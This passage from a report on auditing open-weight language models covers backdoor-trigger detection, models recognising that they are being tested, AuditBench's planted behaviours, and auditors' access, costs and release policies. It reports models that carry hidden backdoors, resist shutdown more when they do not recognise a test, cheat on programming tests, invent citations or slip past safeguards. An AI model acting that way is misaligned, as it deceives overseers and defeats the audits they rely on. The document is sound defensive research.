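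Later that year, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, on these models without showing it the trigger or the harmful behaviour. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it recognised triggered prompts with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the chance that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%.) But the probe can flag a trigger only when somebody sends it, so it is useful for monitoring a model in service and much less useful for an auditor who doesn't know what to send.

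*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that looks for a backdoor's trigger. It relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue in 510 different ways. It collects strings that recur in the output, then tests whether adding one to an ordinary prompt makes the model ignore the rest of the prompt, narrows its range of possible answers and changes what it writes.

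The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed harmful output and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but by the bound above, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. Anyone scanning thousands of uploads would need a much more precise estimate.

Backdoors also turned out to respond to inexact triggers, which helps defenders. In one very small model, a single token of the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. But an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. The largest model in the study had 14 billion weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the scanner as one component of a wider defence. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

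*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested detection on a wider range of targets, about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The defender has the weights and knows what behaviour to worry about, such as complying with harmful requests, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. Three methods that use gradients to search for a trigger never found one, and kept finding general jailbreaks instead.

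A much simpler method did better. The researchers put the planted trigger in a list with about 24,000 random tokens, tried each one on some 150 prompts, and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. This result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers already knew the trigger and had included it. An auditor could try every token in a model's vocabulary, but a two-token trigger would be much harder to find, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has ten billion possible pairs. In one model, 97% of the random tokens also produced the bad behaviour, so ranking first did not help identify the trigger.

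Some backdoors are triggered by meaning, so there is no special token to find. One group of models in the benchmark turned negative whenever a particular famous person came up. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad action to this kind of trigger, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Finding the part of a model that responds to a trigger doesn't necessarily reveal how to stop the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines small models that switch to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. Suppressing other features later in the computation could prevent it.

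### Comparing with a release people trust

An auditor with an earlier release that is known to be clean has an advantage the defenders in *ToxScreen* lacked. Activation differences and crosscoders can show what is new in the later release, but ordinary training also changes a great deal. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to remove those ordinary differences first. They train a copy of the trusted model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 everyday prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but gets no examples of the hidden one. They then score new prompts by how far the two models still disagree:

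$$s(x)=\sum_{\ell}\Big(1-\cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{copy}}(x),\,h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for prompt $x$, and the cosine is 1 when two activations point in the same direction. A high score suggests that the suspect is doing something the copy could not have learned from its training.

One suspect model had a backdoor that produced a Voldemort quote whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, and prompts that showed obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7 above it. Neither kind of prompt set off the backdoor, so an auditor could get close to the trigger without guessing it. In all eight backdoored models, the prompts that did trigger the backdoor scored at least 7 standard deviations above average.

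The method depends on prompts that resemble the trigger in meaning. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, no related topic can lead an auditor to it. The trusted model must also be free of the behaviour being sought. If someone had planted a backdoor in V4-Pro's base model, the April and August versions might both have inherited it, and comparing them could show nothing. The comparison could also miss an unintended harmful behaviour that has been in the model since pretraining.

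The tests covered only models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result "is not a proof of absence".

### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave well because something in the prompt suggests that it is being tested. To check whether a model recognises tests, researchers can ask it directly whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use, as some tasks in the Situational Awareness Dataset do, or count how often it mentions a test in its reasoning. With the weights, they can also train a probe to distinguish the two kinds of prompt using only the model's activations, which may work even if the model never mentions a test.

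*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models separate the two kinds of prompt better as they get larger, following a power law. The study included Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion weights and smaller models from Google and Microsoft. If the pattern holds, V4-Pro should recognise tests more easily than any of them, and Concordia AI did find that V4-Pro often recognised when it was being tested.

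*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found the distinction in all six open-weight models it examined, from Qwen3-8B to Nemotron3-49B, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. That is well above chance but far from reliable, since a probe scoring 0.7 ranks about three pairs in ten in the wrong order. The study also followed OLMo 3 from its base model through several stages of post-training.

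A probe can distinguish test prompts from real ones without the model representing that it is being tested, because test prompts are often tidier or more artificial. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) treats the link between what a probe can read and how a model behaves as an open question. So a higher probe score in a new release wouldn't show that the model had started behaving better in tests than in real use.

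If it had, though, the effect on an audit could be large. Let $r$ be the share of tests a release recognises, $f_{\text{seen}}$ its failure rate on those tests, and $f_{\text{unseen}}$ its failure rate on the rest. The audit then measures

$$f_{\text{measured}}=r\,f_{\text{seen}}+(1-r)\,f_{\text{unseen}}$$

Suppose two releases both resist shutdown in 5% of the tests they recognise and 40% of those they don't. If the old release recognises 20% of the tests and the new one recognises 70%, their measured rates of resistance are 33% and 15.5%. Auditors would conclude that resistance had more than halved, even though both releases would still resist shutdown 40% of the time in real use. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the effect between two releases of the same model.

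Running more tests adds little if a model follows one cautious policy whenever it recognises a test, because each new recognisable test mostly measures that policy again. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* uses information theory to make a similar argument, that the single policy caps how much all the tests together can reveal.

Access to activations partly solves the problem. An auditor can train a separate probe for each release and compare the releases on tests that neither seems to recognise as tests. In the example, both would then show a rate of 40%. The auditor can also steer a model away from the internal pattern associated with tests and see whether its behaviour gets worse. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues that steered such models to act as if they were deployed.

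But steering can also create false evidence. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the models often confessed to faults they didn't have. An auditor who suppresses test recognition and sees more bad behaviour therefore needs a control, such as steering equally hard in a random direction. If random steering increases bad behaviour as much, the auditor can conclude little about test recognition.

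### What auditors find when they know the answer

In a real release, nobody knows what an audit has missed. AuditBench avoids this problem by planting 14 behaviours, including inventing citations about AI safety, cheating on programming tests and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, using either documents or example conversations, followed by one of two kinds of training against confessing. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

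The three best tools worked through text alone, without reading the target's activations. One helper had the target continue plain text, which raised success from 35.5% to 58.0%. Another had the target write the user's side of the conversation (53.2%), and a third wrote the start of the target's replies (51.6%). The researchers call these black-box tools, but like Rager and colleagues' search for forbidden topics, they need the control over raw text that open weights provide. Open weights may therefore help auditors more by letting them prompt the model more freely than by letting them see its internals.

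Tools that read or changed activations had mixed results. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and given the same weaker training. With the stronger training against confessing, they slightly lowered the agent's success rate on both kinds of model. Steering towards honesty cut overall success to 22.3%, partly because it produced false confessions that led the agent to investigate problems that didn't exist.

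Internal access clearly helped the agent find some behaviours but not others. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when someone brought up specific legislation. The agent found this in one of 16 runs by chatting with the model, in eight when it could see features from a sparse autoencoder, and in 15 with each of two helper tools. No internal tool helped it find that another model praised Anthropic's researchers but treated other people normally. The agent identified that behaviour after a helper tool had the model write the user's messages and the model invented users who worked at Anthropic.

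The agent sometimes missed a behaviour even when its tools gave it good evidence. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger agent might have followed the clue, so some of these failures come from the investigator rather than the tools.

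Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, partly because narrow training leaves concentrated traces. The agent also knew there was something to find, whereas an auditor of a real release has to decide when to stop looking.

Haselhorst and colleagues provide some evidence for this difference by testing their method on political censorship in two released Chinese models as well as on backdoored models. Sensitive questions about China scored 5.0 standard deviations above average in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.85 in DeepSeek-7B. The triggers in the backdoored models scored 7 to 205 standard deviations above. Censorship and backdoors are different kinds of behaviour, so the gap doesn't come entirely from the censorship being natural and the backdoors planted.

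Natural flaws can be easier to find in another respect. AuditBench trained its models not to admit what they do, and a backdoor has no visible effect until the model receives the right input. GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025 wasn't hidden in either way, and it was obvious within days of the launch.

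## Who carries out audits, and on what terms

AuditBench provided its AI agent with targets, tools and computing time. Real auditors have to find their own or accept someone else's terms, and most have some stake in the result. Four kinds of organisation carry out most audits.

| Auditor | Usual access | Stake in the result |
|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Downloaded weights on its own servers, and special access to some closed models | National security and trade policy |
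| Evaluator working for the developer | Whatever the developer provides, sometimes before release | Future commissions |
| Academic or non-profit researcher | Public weights and ordinary APIs | Publications and grants |
| Rival company | Public weights or the other company's API, with plenty of computing power | Sales, and its own position on regulation |

### Government institutes

CAISI doesn't need a developer's permission to test an open-weight model. For its July 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's API. CAISI also has access to closed models that few outsiders get. It measured the capabilities of three closed American models, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview, with their system-level safeguards turned off.

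CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and the US government has an interest in how Chinese models compare with American ones. CAISI chose the overall set of benchmarks for its V4-Pro evaluation in advance, so it could not pick tests that gave a convenient result. A government can still decide which subjects to test or publish, as the missing results on political censorship show.

Governments can also test a model before its weights are public. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.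 It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any part of the attack.

The two institutes tested only cyber capabilities, so their report doesn't show whether Kimi K3 is more honest than Kimi K2. They also ran only some of their usual tests because of the way Kimi K3 was hosted. Testing before release was still useful, because a developer can delay publishing the weights if a test finds something serious. But outsiders can't check a hosted model against weights that aren't public yet, so anyone relying on the July results would need to confirm that Moonshot published the same version it had been hosting.

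The joint report scores GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench, a test of writing software exploits. CAISI's own July report scores it at 21.4%, with a stated error of 0.9 points. The setups may have differed, so two reports may not be comparable even when they share an evaluator.

### Evaluators working for the developer

DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to audit V4-Pro. According to Concordia AI, the two agreed on the fee in advance, and it didn't depend on the outcome. DeepSeek didn't review the findings. These terms remove the most direct ways to influence a result, and the audit included unflattering findings about shutdown. But a developer can hire a different evaluator next time, so any evaluator has a reason to avoid displeasing its client.

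ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's new risk policy refers to red-line categories from a framework that Concordia published with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. An evaluator should disclose when it audits a company against standards it helped write, though the connection isn't evidence of bias.

The main advantage of working with the developer is early access. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how the American company let four organisations test its Inkling model before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users. FAR.AI covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research came closest to an alignment audit, testing for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.

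### Academics and non-profits

Researchers outside governments, many of them at universities, developed most of the methods for comparing weights and activations. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) examined what such researchers gain from having the weights. They compared about 250 papers from 2019 to 2024 that needed the weights of an open model with 137 papers that used closed models, and sorted the work into eight kinds.

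| What researchers did with the model | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Continued its pretraining, compressed it, combined it with other models, modified it or measured how it runs on hardware | Weights |
| Fine-tuned it or examined its internals | Usually weights, because APIs offer little of this |
| Prompted it and studied the answers | Any access |

The researchers who used closed models did almost nothing but prompt them. Miller and colleagues chose open-model papers whose research required weights, so those papers can't show how often people use open models in ways that require them. This problem doesn't affect the finding about closed models. The study covered research in general, not audits, but several of the activities correspond to steps in an audit. For example, outsiders can measure what quantization does to a model only if they can compress it themselves.

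Academics wrote or co-wrote nearly 90% of the open-model papers. Most of the models had between 7 and 70 billion weights, which a researcher can run on one GPU or a small cluster. This helps explain why so much of the evidence about internal methods comes from small models. V4-Pro is more than 20 times as large as a model with 70 billion weights.

Independence also has drawbacks. Fangcun AI took no money or special access from DeepSeek, so it had to test V4.1-Flash through the public API. Universities also reward new methods more than repeated measurements. Running the same 500 questions on every Qwen release for five years would be valuable but hard to publish as original research.

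### Rival companies

Anthropic tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete cyber exploits by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques didn't work on safeguarded Claude models.

Anthropic sells a competing product and had restricted its own Mythos Preview because of similar abilities, so it benefits if readers conclude that open release is reckless. The comparison with Claude also favours closed models, because Anthropic controls the filters around Claude, while anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 can run it without filters.

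A rival's tests can still be sound, and others could test this model too. CAISI had already published an assessment on 17 September. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported tests by the security firm Irregular, which found successful multistage attacks and violations of instructions. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October that found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

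GLM-5.3 had at least four outside evaluations in about six weeks, backed by groups with quite different interests. All four focused on cyber capabilities. Governments and companies fund such evaluations because they fear attacks, but no equally rich sponsor funds tests for a gradual rise in flattery or political slant.

### What an audit costs

Memory is the main expense in auditing V4-Pro from its weights. A model with $N$ weights stored at $b$ bits each takes up $Nb/8$ bytes. The table shows the fewest NVIDIA chips that could hold V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion weights, given that an H200 has 141 GB of memory and a B300 has 288 GB.

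| Precision | Memory for the weights | H200 chips | B300 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 3.2 TB | 23 | 12 |
| 8-bit | 1.6 TB | 12 | 6 |
| 4-bit | 0.8 TB | 6 | 3 |

These are minimums, because the model also needs memory for the text it is processing. The August version is slightly larger, at 1.7 trillion weights with its extra module, according to SemiAnalysis.

An auditor might rent two machines with eight B300s each, one for each version. At an assumed price of $5 per chip per hour, a week costs 2 × 8 × 168 × $5 = $13,440. A funded laboratory can afford that, but a graduate student probably can't. Staff time to write the tests and read the answers is an additional cost.

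Retraining takes far more memory. Full fine-tuning with a standard optimiser needs about 16 bytes per weight, because it also stores gradients and running averages. For V4-Pro, that is 25.6 TB, or at least 89 B300s. Training a small LoRA adapter instead needs much less, so auditors can still test how easily training removes V4-Pro's refusals without that much hardware.

V4's MIT licence does not prevent an audit, though other open-weight licences can be more restrictive. The terms can also depend on how an auditor accesses the model. For example, NVIDIA offers the August V4-Pro as a trial service under its own terms, although the weights are under the MIT licence.

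Someone also has to keep the old versions. When a company retires a closed model, nobody can replicate findings about it, as Miller and colleagues point out. Open weights avoid this problem only if a copy survives. A developer can delete its Hugging Face page, and people who download a model to use it may replace it when a better one comes out. At 8 bits per weight, both V4-Pro versions take up about 3.3 TB and fit on a single hard drive. To make an audit repeatable years later, the archivist also has to keep the tokenizer, the prompt-formatting scripts and the file hashes.

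### DeepSeek's December 2026 policy

Developers decide whether to release weights that outsiders can audit. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of the policy it uses for this decision. The summary covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

For each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest downloadable models and the leading closed ones. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes the three resulting tiers.

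| Tier | The model's position in a risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the frontier | Analysis of red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Written evidence of a sufficient margin below the red lines, and committee approval |

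Red lines are levels of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The committee has at least seven members from the company's own teams and may invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews notes that the policy requires one approval to host a model and another for its weights.

DeepSeek also has to test candidates for open release without the filters it uses on its own service. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) presents this as a rule for all open-weight candidates, while the technology site Zhidongxi lists it as a condition for L2. The test makes sense either way, because people who download the weights won't have DeepSeek's filters.

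Each evaluation covers what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, which is the part that concerns alignment, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. The *Beijing News* reports that the policy's definition of loss of control includes deception, seeking power and resisting changes to the model's goals. A release that has become more likely to deceive people should therefore attract attention, but one that has become more sycophantic or politically slanted might not.

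The tiers also don't measure change from one DeepSeek release to the next. Suppose April's model resists shutdown in 10% of tests and August's in 25%. August's model could still be in L1 if the strongest open-weight model poses a greater risk of loss of control. The threshold for L1 also rises whenever another company releases a more dangerous open-weight model. DeepSeek says it considers a release's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, which could limit this problem if the company gives the cumulative contribution enough weight.

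Every release will come with a model card. According to Zhidongxi, the card will describe the data used in pretraining and post-training, summarise DeepSeek's own and outside evaluations, and explain why the company decided to release the model. That is more than the August card for V4-Pro offered on safety. The data description could help auditors trace the cause of a change if it gives the mixture and filtering method rather than another list of broad categories.

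If DeepSeek hosts a model but withholds its weights, outsiders can't compare its activations with those of the previous release, fine-tune it or keep a copy. They would know as little about the cause of a change as they did with GPT-4o. Under the policy, DeepSeek is most likely to withhold the weights of its most capable models, where a hidden fault could do the most harm. Outsiders also couldn't use the weights to check whether DeepSeek had put the model in the right tier.

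### Releasing a model in stages

Some developers delay releasing a model's weights as a middle option between publishing and withholding them. Thinking Machines Lab proposes widening access gradually as evidence accumulates, for example from a monitored API to fine-tuning on the company's servers. At each step, it would choose the most open option the evidence supports.

Before publishing Inkling's weights, the company also fine-tuned the model to bring out its worst capabilities. It concluded that Inkling probably wouldn't add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. This test is similar to DeepSeek's for L1 and has the same weakness if every developer compares its model against a rising baseline of risk.

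Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners tested it, then released them under an MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is enough to run a prepared set of tests on two versions of a model, but it leaves little time to train a crosscoder or follow up strange results. Partners who have only an API can't do either properly. A developer looking for alignment problems would do better to give some auditors the weights during the delay.

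### What EU rules require

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty already applies to models released since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Developers use a European Commission template to list the main datasets, the most heavily scraped websites and the AI models used to generate synthetic data. The list of AI models could help an auditor who suspects distillation. The summary doesn't include the training data, so nobody could use it to repeat the training.

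Open models get a partial exemption. If the licence allows free use, modification and sharing, and the weights and basic information about the model are public, the developer doesn't have to prepare the Act's technical documentation for regulators and downstream companies. It still has to publish the training summary and have a copyright policy.

The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, whose developers must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such risk when training takes more than $10^{25}$ operations. A common estimate is six operations per active weight for each training token. For V4-Pro's pretraining, that gives

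$$6\times(49\times10^{9})\times(33\times10^{12})\approx 9.7\times10^{24}$$

This is just below the threshold, but post-training also counts, so the total may well exceed it. DeepSeek hasn't published enough for outsiders to know. An EU code of practice, which is voluntary to sign, adds that developers of systemic-risk models should adopt a safety and security framework.

### Whether scrutiny justifies release

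The best argument for publishing weights is that people no developer would have thought to invite can audit the model. Rager and colleagues needed nobody's approval to test a compressed copy of R1-1776, and they found censorship that Perplexity had missed in its own testing. Other researchers could check their work. Thinking Machines Lab says open weights make a developer's assumptions and biases "inspectable and revisable", so people can correct a fault as well as report it.

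Supporters also doubt that restrictions would keep dangerous abilities from malicious people. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica, who argues that limits on American developers won't stop them from obtaining similar models elsewhere. Stoica also objects to leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. Closed models can also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the commercial American models that Hugging Face tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model.

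Opponents reply that repeating an audit can't undo a release. Concordia published its findings more than three months after DeepSeek released the August V4-Pro, so a serious finding could only have served as a warning. Even good safeguards don't solve this, because people who host a model themselves can get around them, as CAISI points out. Baptista and Chen report the same criticism of Z.ai's protections for GLM-5.3.

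The risk is also growing as open models catch up. AISI, the British institute, estimates that the best open-weight model of June 2026 was 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Defenders therefore have less time to prepare between when an ability first appears and when anyone can download a model that has it.

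Opponents can also argue that much of the scrutiny doesn't require public release. A company could let qualified researchers study the weights on secure machines, or offer an API that returns activations. Miller and colleagues accept that such access is possible in theory, but note that companies limit it to protect their intellectual property and revenue. Auditors also can't learn everything that matters from the weights. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including an agent's permissions.

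Much of the disagreement is about what would happen without the release. If equally dangerous models are already available to download, publishing another adds little risk, and the gain in scrutiny is a good reason to do it. Scrutiny is a much weaker reason to release a model well beyond anything already public, because private access could provide much of it. But companies choose the auditors when they offer such access, and the record of closed models suggests they won't offer it widely unless they are forced to.

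Publishing the weights later would allow some of the audits that withholding them prevents. Under DeepSeek's policy, a model in L3 today could drop to L1 once stronger open-weight models exist, which might take less than a year at the pace AISI measured for cyber capabilities. Outsiders could then compare the withheld version with its predecessor and check the company's claims about it. For this to work, DeepSeek would have to publish hashes of the weights when it first offers the model through its API, and keep those weights unchanged.
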